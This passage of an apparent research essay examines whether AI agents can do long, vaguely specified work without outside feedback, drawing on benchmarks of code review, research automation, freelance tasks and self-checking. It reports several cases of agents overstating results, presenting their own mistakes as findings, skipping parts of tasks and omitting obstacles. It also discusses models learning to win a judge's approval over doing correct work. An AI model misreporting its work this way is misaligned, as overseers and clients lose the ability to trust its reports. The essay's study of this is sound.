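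The blog Entropic Thoughts drew a stronger conclusion from the same results, that language models had not become better programmers for over a year. A constant merge rate predicted METR's results slightly better than a rising one. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reply to that analysis, objected that the choice of models could have made the merge rate look constant. Three of the five models were versions of Sonnet, which is not Anthropic's largest model. Five models of different sizes from two companies are too few to establish either a plateau or a trend. Comparing the two versions of FrontierCode doesn't establish either one, because Cognition changed the tasks and the criteria between versions.

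### Missing context as another explanation

Agents may fail review because they lack knowledge of the project, which is a different problem from lacking feedback. A maintainer knows which functions already exist, why an odd piece of code is there and what colleagues will object to. A newcomer can get this context from documentation or a conversation before starting, whereas feedback can come only once there is some work to judge.

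Kwa and colleagues' comparison of maintainers and contractors shows how much context can matter. METR took five real issues from its own code, split one into two tasks, and gave them all to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It didn't limit the issues to ones a program could grade. METR also timed outside contractors on four of the tasks.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | o1's average score, from 0 to 1 |
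|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an error about a missing file | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.875 |
| Reweight the data in a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, scoring only 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the issue that METR split | 5 minutes | 69 minutes, on a slightly different version | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes, scoring 0.75 | 0 |

The contractors' times predict o1's results better. The model had a time horizon of 39 minutes. With that horizon and the earlier slope again, METR's formula predicts an average success rate on these tasks of 80% from the maintainers' times and 33% from the contractors' times. o1's average score was 0.43. But neither set of times explains why o1 nearly always succeeded on two of the tasks and never on the other two. The last task in the table was the simplest for the maintainers, and all three models failed it in about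 30 attempts.

The contractors were skilled programmers, and METR attributes their slowness to unfamiliarity with the code. Context alone can therefore change the time a task takes by a factor of 5 to 18. That is enough to explain the whole difference between the horizons under tests and under maintainers, whether the ratio is 3 or 6. Forecasters who treat that ratio as the effect of missing feedback could be measuring the effect of missing context instead.

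Agents and contractors lack different things, however. Contractors had to ask what a tool was for or look up a statistical method. The agents didn't need that help, but they had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Much of that context was in files they could have read, so agents may need to get better at looking for it more than they need someone to supply it.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving some agents a thorough account of the project before they start and others a reviewer's comments on their first draft. FrontierCode partly meets the first condition, because it gives agents the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The best models still earned no more than half the available points. General guidelines evidently aren't enough, but they leave out most of what a maintainer knows, and Cognition deliberately tests requirements that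 an agent has to infer from the code.

### What one round of review would change

The agent surely had some changes rejected for breaking rules nobody had told it. In the 2025 study, METR didn't specify what documentation the project required or that every important part needed permanent tests. METR did tell the agent to search the project for relevant information, test its solution and run any formatting checks, but three of the four changes that passed the tests still had formatting or type errors. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with quality and project standards in the later study, and doesn't claim the agents were incapable of passing review.

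Agents also had only one try, whereas human developers usually submit a change, read the reviewer's comments and submit it again. Most changes that a project merges have been revised this way, so METR was comparing agents' first drafts with the final versions of human work.

The 2025 faults suggest how much a round of comments could matter. Of the 15 changes METR examined, six had three of the five faults, six had four, and three had all five. Suppose a reviewer points out every fault, the agent has an independent 80% chance of repairing each one, and its repairs cause no new faults. A change with three faults then becomes fit to merge 0.8³ = 51% of the time, one with four faults 41% of the time, and one with five faults 33% of the time. On average, the project could merge about 6.5 of the 15 changes.

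| Chance of repairing each fault | No review | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 0 | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| 95% | 0 | 12.4 | 14.9 |

Missing documentation is easier to repair than a function that does the wrong thing, so no single probability of repair is realistic. Still, the same drafts could yield none or most of the 15, depending on how many times someone reviews them. A count of zero is weak evidence of how close an agent is to useful work when a reviewer is available.

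A reviewer's comments on a draft are external feedback, so an agent that needs them has not reached the vague-request milestone, however quickly it responds. By contrast, documentation rules that the agent gets at the start count as part of the specification. The one-try rule is therefore unfair as a comparison with human developers, but it is right for this forecast provided the agent gets the context a new colleague would get.

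METR's time horizon doesn't establish how much review to allow. In January 2026, Kwa wrote for METR that an AI with a three-year horizon might replace either a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager or one who works completely alone. METR could not tell which, because it had no tasks with several rounds of human interaction.

Records of real projects have the opposite problem, because they include help that is hard to separate from the agent's own work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 717 changes proposed by agents and concluded that acceptance alone is a poor measure of an agent's ability. Some accepted changes depended on reviewers' comments or reviewers' own edits, while some rejections had to do with how the project was run. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 8,106 proposed fixes and similarly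 found that failing tests and incomplete repairs often accompanied rejection, but so did problems of timing and workflow.

Agents look better when judged by what happens to their changes after a merge. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of code quality and later maintenance, the five commercial agents in the study differed more from one another than from human developers. Projects had already accepted these changes, many presumably after review, so the results show what agents can contribute with external feedback but are much weaker evidence of what they can finish without it.

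## Testing agents on research and paid work with no supplied check

The code changes that maintainers review usually take a few hours of work, far less than the month-long projects in the vague-request milestone. During 2026, several groups tested agents on jobs closer to that milestone, including whole research projects and paid freelance work. The agents had no test suite for checking whether they were finished, but some had other kinds of feedback, which limits what their failures can show about the gap.

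### Inventing a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a language model learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. A sandbox kept them off the internet. Epoch AI's researchers then reviewed the submissions and compared the gains with SDPO's.

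Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% when the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models' write-ups overstated their findings.

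These agents had feedback. They could train a model with a new method, measure the result and compare it with the baseline until their GPU time ran out. The measurements took a lot of compute and were noisy, since near-identical runs could give different scores, but they showed roughly whether an idea had worked. The agents still lacked a sense of direction, as Greenblatt's agents did in his AI research task. Prime Intellect saw a similar weakness on a task where agents could improve a measurable result step by step. The models it tested differed greatly in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

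Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better on the SDPO task, but their training data probably included the paper, and both showed signs of having memorised it. Astra built its method on a partial reimplementation of SDPO and searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Their scores therefore measure how well a model carries out an idea it already has, so a forecaster can't compare them with Sol's 15% to measure how fast discovery is improving.

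The newer models' results are still informative because neither model matched the original paper. Fable 5 didn't match it even when the researchers gave it the paper's text, so a shortage of ideas can't fully explain the low scores. The results also show that a test of this kind can't be reused once the next generation of models has read the answer. Repeating it requires a new paper, which may be easier or harder to match.

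### Two unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to the vague-request milestone. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then had the researchers who wrote the paper grade the result as if reviewing it for a leading conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other asked for a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

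For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, separate credits for GPUs, a virtual machine and full web access. The authors gave no hints about promising approaches. They intervened three times: to work around a software bug, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for more readable drafts. Only the last was a comment on the work, and it concerned the prose.

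The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Before the results came in, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The reviewers objected that the data was mostly hand-picked or synthetic, that the experiments didn't support the conclusions, and that the prose was so dense that it was hard to tell what the agent had done. They also found little that was new. The detector agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that step "a huge leap".

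Both agents had started with ideas that the authors found reasonable and close to their own first attempts, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent tried and discarded six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then never changed its approach again. Each agent left more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent, so a larger budget alone would probably not have helped.

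The agents also received some feedback on their work. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, read their drafts, and they could send drafts to outside AI reviewing tools. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human authors later named. The agents responded with small repairs, narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to start the project over.

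AI 2027 does not require a superhuman coder to choose which experiments to run, so Opus 4.8 failed mainly at work that the forecast leaves out. But it also abandoned an approach after one weak trial, stopped with more than half of its money unspent and exceeded a page limit it was told about. Those faults would also cause trouble in an ordinary software project, such as a month-long job with a vague brief.

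The evidence has other weaknesses. There were only two papers, and the judges had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. Nobody gave a human researcher the same question and six days to answer it, and the original authors had worked for months. Luck in reviewing is a weaker objection. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. This is a reason to distrust a narrow rejection, but these papers were far from being accepted.

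A second model failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sol improved on the first attempt by finding a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. The same restriction may have lowered Fable 5's score on the SDPO task.

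Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports a broader test from November 2026, with 25 machine-learning research challenges. The agents get 12 hours and powerful GPUs, and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. Unlike the SDPO task, this test supplies no metric, but it also gives agents much less time than Kirgis and colleagues did.

### Freelance jobs, judged as a client would

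In research, agents must work without feedback and also come up with new ideas. Most paid work needs fewer new ideas, and agents' scores on it have risen quickly. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web development. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. The median project takes a professional 11.5 hours, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

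The agent gets the client's brief and files and delivers a finished product. Human evaluators compare the product with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. Scale Labs takes the majority vote of three evaluators and reports 94.4% agreement among them. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

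The table gives the best published rate at four points in time. The rates for 2025, the first half of 2026 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic published the November figure, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. The number of projects is calculated from the rate, assuming agents attempted all 240.

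| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Cheaper models improved too. Anthropic's Opus line rose from 4.2% (version 4.6) to 8.3% (version 4.8) and then 21.3% (version 5.5), and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. The best rate has doubled about every three months. That can't continue much longer, because one more doubling would bring it to 83%.

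Better models explain only part of the rise. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, a GPU when the job needed one and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. It also added a critic, a second agent that examines each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. The Center says the critic improved results, but it didn't measure by how much. An older model such as Opus 4.6 might have scored well above 4.2% with the same help. The critic works from the same brief as the worker, and neither gets feedback from the client before delivery.

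Measuring the trend accurately required human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on earlier models, with a pass rate of about 3%. On newer models it was far too generous, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models nearly correctly but made the rise in pass rates look much steeper than it was. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, along with a 3D model that a judge would have to open to see was malformed.

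This is the most encouraging evidence so far that agents can satisfy people without feedback during the work, but it falls short of the vague-request milestone in two respects. First, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't show that agents can do a whole profession. One client, for example, wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic images in rose and yellow gold, a request that leaves little to misunderstand. Second, most of the projects are much shorter than a month.

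Project length matters less here than it does for software. In the July results, agents did no worse on projects that took professionals longer, and perhaps slightly better. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, and finished in minutes some that took professionals a long time. A forecaster therefore can't convert the 41.3% into a time horizon. It is also unclear how much of the rise has to do with feedback, because many of the early failures may have happened because agents used drawing and animation software poorly.

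### The same models at a research institute

Results were much worse when Epoch AI tested agents on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the agents on a list of requirements for each task, holding them to the standards the institute applies to its employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. The institute would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

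The agents were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A colleague who asked for the experiment would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

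In the follow-up *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, and none met the employee standard. Yet Fable 5.2 satisfied the judges on two-fifths of the freelance projects. The freelance briefs supply most of what the job requires, whereas an office task such as making a new graphic for Epoch AI requires the agent to work out the house style from examples. The office tasks are therefore a closer match for the milestone, although there are far fewer of them.

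The way Epoch AI chooses its tasks also affects the results. Hong and colleagues dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks makes sense for finding out what agents still can't do. But if researchers remove each task that agents master, the remaining tasks will always show agents failing, however much of the job agents already do.

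### What a pass mark hides

A pass-or-fail verdict can also stay the same while the work steadily improves. In 2026 a researcher who builds benchmarks for hard-to-check tasks showed this with 12 OpenAI models, from a version of GPT-3 to GPT-5.6. Each model tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. That paper proposed using debate to keep AI systems honest, with two systems arguing opposite sides and a weaker judge choosing between them.

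In the experiment, the judge is a small neural network that has learned to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two debaters argue over an image. One defends the true digit and the other commits to a false one, and they take turns revealing pixels until the judge has six and picks a winner. The debaters choose their pixels with a tree search, which looks ahead through many possible continuations of the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

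Almost no attempt produced a fully correct program until GPT-5, so by that measure the ability seemed to arrive all at once. All three attempts by GPT-5.6 succeeded. But the number of requirements met rose from GPT-3.5 onward. GPT-3.5 could define the digit classifier but not train it on sparse pixels. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts. The reasoning model o1 wrote a real tree search in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 got nearly everything right but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate.

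The pass rate lags so far behind because an agent must meet all 14 requirements to get the whole program right. If it meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, an attempt succeeds with probability p¹⁴, and at least one of three independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p¹⁴)³.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 | Chance that at least one of three attempts does |
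|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 80% | 4% | 13% |
| 90% | 23% | 54% |
| 95% | 49% | 87% |
| 99% | 87% | over 99% |

Raising an agent's success rate on each requirement from 50% to 80% improves the work a lot but hardly changes the pass rate. Going from 90% to 99% takes the agent from failing most of the time to succeeding most of the time. The office tasks at Epoch AI could be in the range where improvements hardly change the pass rate. On a list of 14 requirements, an agent that met each one 65% of the time would produce acceptable work in about one attempt in 400, and one that met each 80% of the time would still fail 24 times out of 25. A manager who only asked whether the work was usable would see little difference between the two agents.

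But partial scores can mislead in the other direction. Real requirements aren't equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that agents may be collecting points on the easier ones. If ten of 14 requirements are routine and four need a kind of judgement that agents lack, the score will climb to 71% and stay there. Extending the earlier trend would then have predicted success too soon. The debate experiment had no such plateau, but nobody could have known that from the 2023 partial scores.

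The replication also covers only one task, with three attempts per model and models from a single company. The researcher wrote the requirements and scored the attempts against them. The method had been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on the paper and other people's code for it, and newer models may have been trained on more of both. Most importantly, the requirements cover only whether the program is correct, not whether the experiment was worth running or whether its results support a conclusion, which is where Opus 4.8 failed. The replication is good evidence that pass-or-fail scores can hide years of progress, but weak evidence that they are hiding it in open-ended research.

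Scale Labs has a measure for paid work that can show an agent improving before a client would accept any of its work. Reviewers compare two agents' deliverables, with the professional's version as a reference, and Scale Labs converts their choices into Elo ratings like those used in chess. The ratings are relative, so they don't show how far the best agent is from producing work a client would accept.

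### Which results show a trend

Forecasting the feedback gap requires knowing how well agents do now and how fast they are improving. Most of these tests measure only current performance.

| Test | Models compared on the same work | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a training method | Two from mid-2026, plus two newer ones that knew the answer | A level |
| Two unpublished research questions | Opus 4.8 on both, GPT-5.6 Sol on one | A level |
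| Epoch AI's office tasks | Six models in October 2026, then a follow-up with newer ones | A level, since every verdict was a failure |
| Remote Labor Index | Agents from October 2025 to November 2026 | A trend, mixed with changes in tools and budgets |
| Debate experiment | 12 models over about three years | A trend, on one published task |

Only two of the five measure a trend, and neither shows how the feedback gap has changed. Measuring that change would require testing agents on the same jobs with and without a client or scoring program that responds during the work. The index tests them only without such feedback, so its rise could come from skills that would have improved results in both cases. The rise is still evidence against the view that agents are improving only where a program can score them, because human judges accepted about 16 times as many of the index's projects in November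 2026 as a year earlier.

Open-ended research has no comparable series yet. Kirgis and colleagues also ran both of their questions on Opus 4.8 with extended reasoning turned off, and the resulting papers were clearly worse, but that compares two settings of one model. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the team plans to repeat its shadow evaluations regularly. Each round will need fresh unpublished papers, and with only two papers a round, one unusually easy question could be mistaken for the improvement expected from a new model generation.

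## Judging whether agents can make their own feedback

In the tests on research and freelance work, people judged the results only after the agents had finished, so the agents had to decide when the work was good enough. The feedback gap would close if agents could create a check nearly as good as the missing external feedback. They can write tests based on the request, review their own work, have other agents review it, ask the user, or run small experiments.

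### How accurate a check has to be

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt and makes ten independent attempts. With a perfect checker, it succeeds whenever at least one attempt is right, which happens 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Now suppose the checker accepts 90% of right answers but also 20% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first answer the checker accepts. Of 100 attempts, 20 are right and 80 are wrong. The checker accepts 18 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, so 18 of the 34 accepted answers, or 53%, are right. About 2% of the time the checker accepts none of the ten attempts, so the agent's overall success rate is 52%.

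For K attempts that each succeed with probability p, and a checker that accepts a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the formula is:

success = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b) × [1 − (1 − pa − (1 − p)b)^K]

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Success with ten attempts |
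|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 52% |
| 100% | 20% | 55% |
| 90% | 10% | 66% |
| 90% | 5% | 75% |
| 90% | 1% | 84% |
| 50% | 5% | 56% |
| 100% | 0% | 89% |

Having the checker accept every right answer raises the success rate by only 3 percentage points, while halving the share of wrong answers it accepts raises it by 14. Even a checker that rejects half of the right answers does better than the original if it accepts only 5% of the wrong ones. With the original checker, allowing unlimited attempts would raise success only from 52% to 53%. Doubling the agent's own success rate to 40% would raise overall success to 75%.

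These figures assume that errors are independent, which is optimistic. An agent that mistakes credit notes for invoices may do so in all ten attempts, and a checker built on the same model may accept the error every time.

### Tests written from the request

According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), self-made tests are weak because the agent writes both the program and the tests from one interpretation of the specification, so both can contain the same mistake.

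Agents also write weak tests when they understand the specification well. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. They then ran the suites on faulty copies of the applications, with one requirement broken in each copy. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5% of the faults, and GPT-6 Astra caught 50.1%. Yet 96% of Opus 5's tests were valid, and programs it built from the same specifications passed 92% of the reference tests.

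The agents mostly tested the main functions and left out combinations of inputs. For example, one specification required a search command to accept several files, but GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed a faulty copy that ignored the second. Letting Sol run the original application raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so unclear specifications were not the main problem. But on 30 applications, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when Egashira and colleagues replaced their specifications with the developers' own documentation, which was less detailed. A one-sentence request would presumably lower the score further.

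A test suite that misses nearly half of single faults may still reject most bad programs, because a bad program often has several faults. If each of three faults had an independent 55% chance of detection, the suite would catch at least one 91% of the time. The agent would still have to find all three to correct the program.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, observed how agents use such tests. Ten agents built 73 software features in stages, receiving a new specification at each stage but not being told whether the earlier stages worked. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 74% of stages, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests accepted about 77% of correct work and 70% of incorrect work. In the ten-attempt example, a checker with these rates would raise success from 20% to 22%.

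Timing explains part of this poor result. An agent keeps repairing its work until its tests pass, so by the end the tests have exposed most of the errors they can expose. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined self-checking earlier, when an agent first had a complete solution. Across ten agents, the first round of self-checking passed 90% of right solutions and about 39% of wrong ones, which would give 37% in the ten-attempt example. The agents then repaired 49% of the errors they detected, and their average success rate rose from 32% at the first complete solution to 57% at the end.

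That is a large gain without a supplied test suite, though some of it came with external feedback. In Luo and colleagues' example, the agent discovered its mistake because a compiler rejected its proof.

Telling agents to write more tests seems to achieve little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 real software issues. GPT-5.2 normally wrote new test files for 2.4% of them. When told to write tests, it did so for nearly all of them but still solved 359 issues, the same total as before. It solved 27 that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved. Two other models solved 13 and 9 fewer issues when told not to write test files, differences small enough to be chance. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests, so the result doesn't show how they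 would manage with no tests at all.

Some ways of organising the work help agents write working tests. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) reports on 100 requirements for which an agent had failed to write working tests. A plain retry succeeded on 39, and a retry succeeded on 74 when the agent also received the tests it had already written for smaller, related requirements.

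### Reviewing finished work

Early results on self-review were discouraging. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback (recounted in Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, 2026). A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues argued that earlier successes had often depended on unfair comparisons or impractical set-ups. Results were more mixed by 2025, when *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reported gains both with and without outside sources, though the gains were steadier with them.

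Stav and colleagues found that how much models improve their answers by reconsidering them, without tools or hints, depends heavily on the type of task. On logic puzzles in which a model must choose true or false for each variable so that every condition holds, reconsidering removed 66% of the errors on average and made a right answer wrong in at most 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. In one reasoning benchmark, models gained more on the types of question whose answers were easier to verify. Self-review therefore helps least on the vague, hard-to-check work that the feedback gap concerns.

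A separate reviewer isn't judging its own draft, but the results for code are contradictory. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, had ten models review 2,180 changes to real Python projects, half right and half wrong. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong changes. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the right ones. No model's acceptance rate for right changes was more than 15 percentage points above its rate for wrong ones. With such a reviewer, the success rate in the ten-attempt example would be at most 28%.

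*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested a coding agent in a much easier setting, giving it 300 short programs from HumanEval, a public set of small coding problems. The agent accepted none of the 157 faulty programs and rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. With those error rates, the ten-attempt example reaches 83%.

The two tests differ in the source of the errors as well as the size of the programs. Agents wrote the wrong changes in BOBA and had already submitted them as complete, so the easiest errors to spot were probably gone. A reviewer's accuracy on ordinary bugs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the bugs that remain when a capable agent has finished. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from reviewing its own work than GPT-5.5 did. Opus spent 86 seconds on a typical task before any review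 and GPT-5.5 spent 39, so Opus may have already caught more of its errors.

Adding reviewers from other companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models. On one leaderboard in that analysis, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors. The test suites of Egashira and colleagues overlap similarly. Opus 5's suites caught 54% of the planted faults, and adding two other models' suites raised this only to 59%.

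### Asking the user and running small experiments

Adding reviewers cannot recover a preference that the client never stated. Asking the client can recover some of these preferences, as it did in *LHAW*, and ordinary use suggests that agents often have something to ask. Users followed up in 44% of 8,728 coding sessions at Tencent. Wang and colleagues report that 30% of first follow-ups added a constraint and 20% clarified a requirement. Some of these users could have given the same information at the start if the agent had asked. Others may have known what they wanted only after seeing a draft, in which case their comments would be external feedback.

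An agent can run an experiment to learn facts about the program itself. Much of what Chen and colleagues counted as test files worked this way, since the files contained more statements that print a value for the agent to read than statements that check one.

But agents often skip experiments that would settle a doubt. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended with one of the agent's own tests failing. In 321 of them, the agent decided that the failure was unrelated to its work or already existed. It could have checked by running the same test on the code it started with, but it did so in only 23. The agents may often have been right, because 45% of the stages that ended with a failing self-made test passed the hidden tests, but they had no good way to tell without the experiment.

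### Whether agents report what went wrong

A check that only the agent sees is useful to a client only if the agent reports the result honestly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both overstated their results in Epoch AI's training-method test. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes a related problem. When he began automating safety research, Claude Opus 4.5 consistently skipped large parts of the task.

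OpenAI reported a narrower problem when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026. In two of its tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its coding agent, Codex. The models could therefore report the obstacles, at least in many cases, but did not do so by default.

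Agents need more external feedback when they don't report obstacles. A client who learns that a file was missing can send it, but a client who is told that everything went well has to either inspect the whole project or trust it.

### What training rewards

Training may explain some of these habits. In verifiable-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, a program decides whether an answer earns a reward. The method suits mathematics and code with good tests, but it gives a model little direct practice at work that no program can grade. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that even within software, far more programs pass a set of tests than meet the specification behind it. Rewarding a model for passing the tests therefore doesn't train it to check whether its code also meets the specification.

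Rubric rewards are meant to extend the method. Somebody lists what a good answer should contain, and a model grades the answer on each item. In the simpler model-judge reward, a model grades the answer as a whole. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes systems that use programs, model judges or rubrics to train models to correct themselves. One applies a rubric to each step of the reasoning, so that a model can't get rewards for unnecessary corrections.

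A model can also learn from a rubric while it is still far from success. In the debate experiment, a model that met each of the 14 requirements half the time would almost never earn a reward given only for complete success. A rubric would give it about seven points on a typical attempt, and more as it improved.

A model trained on a judge's feedback may learn the judge's mistakes. If the best reviewer in BOBA were used as a training reward, it would reward correct code only 15 percentage points more often than wrong code, and it might be easier for a model to get the reviewer's approval than to write correct code. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge had a related weakness, as it was too generous to newer models. A judge may also favour its own style, a bias that earlier research found most clearly in judgements of a text's general quality, according to *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent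 in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026).

### Does the skill carry over?

If training on checkable work also improves uncheckable work, developers need rubrics much less. Luo and colleagues tested part of this. They had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the continuations that a program had scored as successful. Three Qwen models improved by 10 to 17 percentage points on terminal tasks. On real software issues, a kind of task not used in training, two gained about 2 and 4 points and the smallest lost about 2.

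Training the same models on the stronger model's complete runs, including its own first solutions, lowered their scores on the software issues by 6 to 26 points. So whether the skill carries over depends on how developers teach it. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and programs graded both kinds of task, so it can't show that skill at checking carries over to work that only a person can judge.

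The share of freelance projects that human judges accepted rose steeply. This is more relevant but harder to interpret, because skills from checkable work may have carried over, or developers may have trained their models directly on similar projects with rubrics and model judges.

Lifland's low estimate of the feedback gap, in his forecast with Jurkovic, relies on this kind of transfer from the poorly checked steps in long projects to vaguer work. But Greenblatt reports in the Redwood Research essay that, in his experience, agents' taste and judgement (their ability to make good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward) improve substantially more slowly than their general skill.

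Greenblatt suggests that judgement doesn't carry over well between fields, and that it comes mostly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, or from reinforcement learning in the same field. He puts pretraining progress at perhaps a half to a third of the speed of AI progress overall. If judgement improved only at that rate, it would fall another six to eight months behind overall progress each year. He also expected unusually fast pretraining progress in 2026, which would make judgement fall behind more slowly.

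BOBA provides evidence for Lifland's side. In it, agents work through 20 requests in a row on the same project without being told whether any of their work was right. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, left a fully working project in 39% of its attempts. Opus 5, from July, did so in 62%, and Opus 5.5, from September, in 67%. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the share of attempts with no failure at any point rose from 27.5% to 55.8%, which means that the failure rate per request fell from about 6% to 3%. According to the error-repair formula, halving the error rate lengthens the projects an agent can finish by as much as halving the share of errors it leaves unrepaired. Agents can therefore come to need less feedback without getting better at checking their work.

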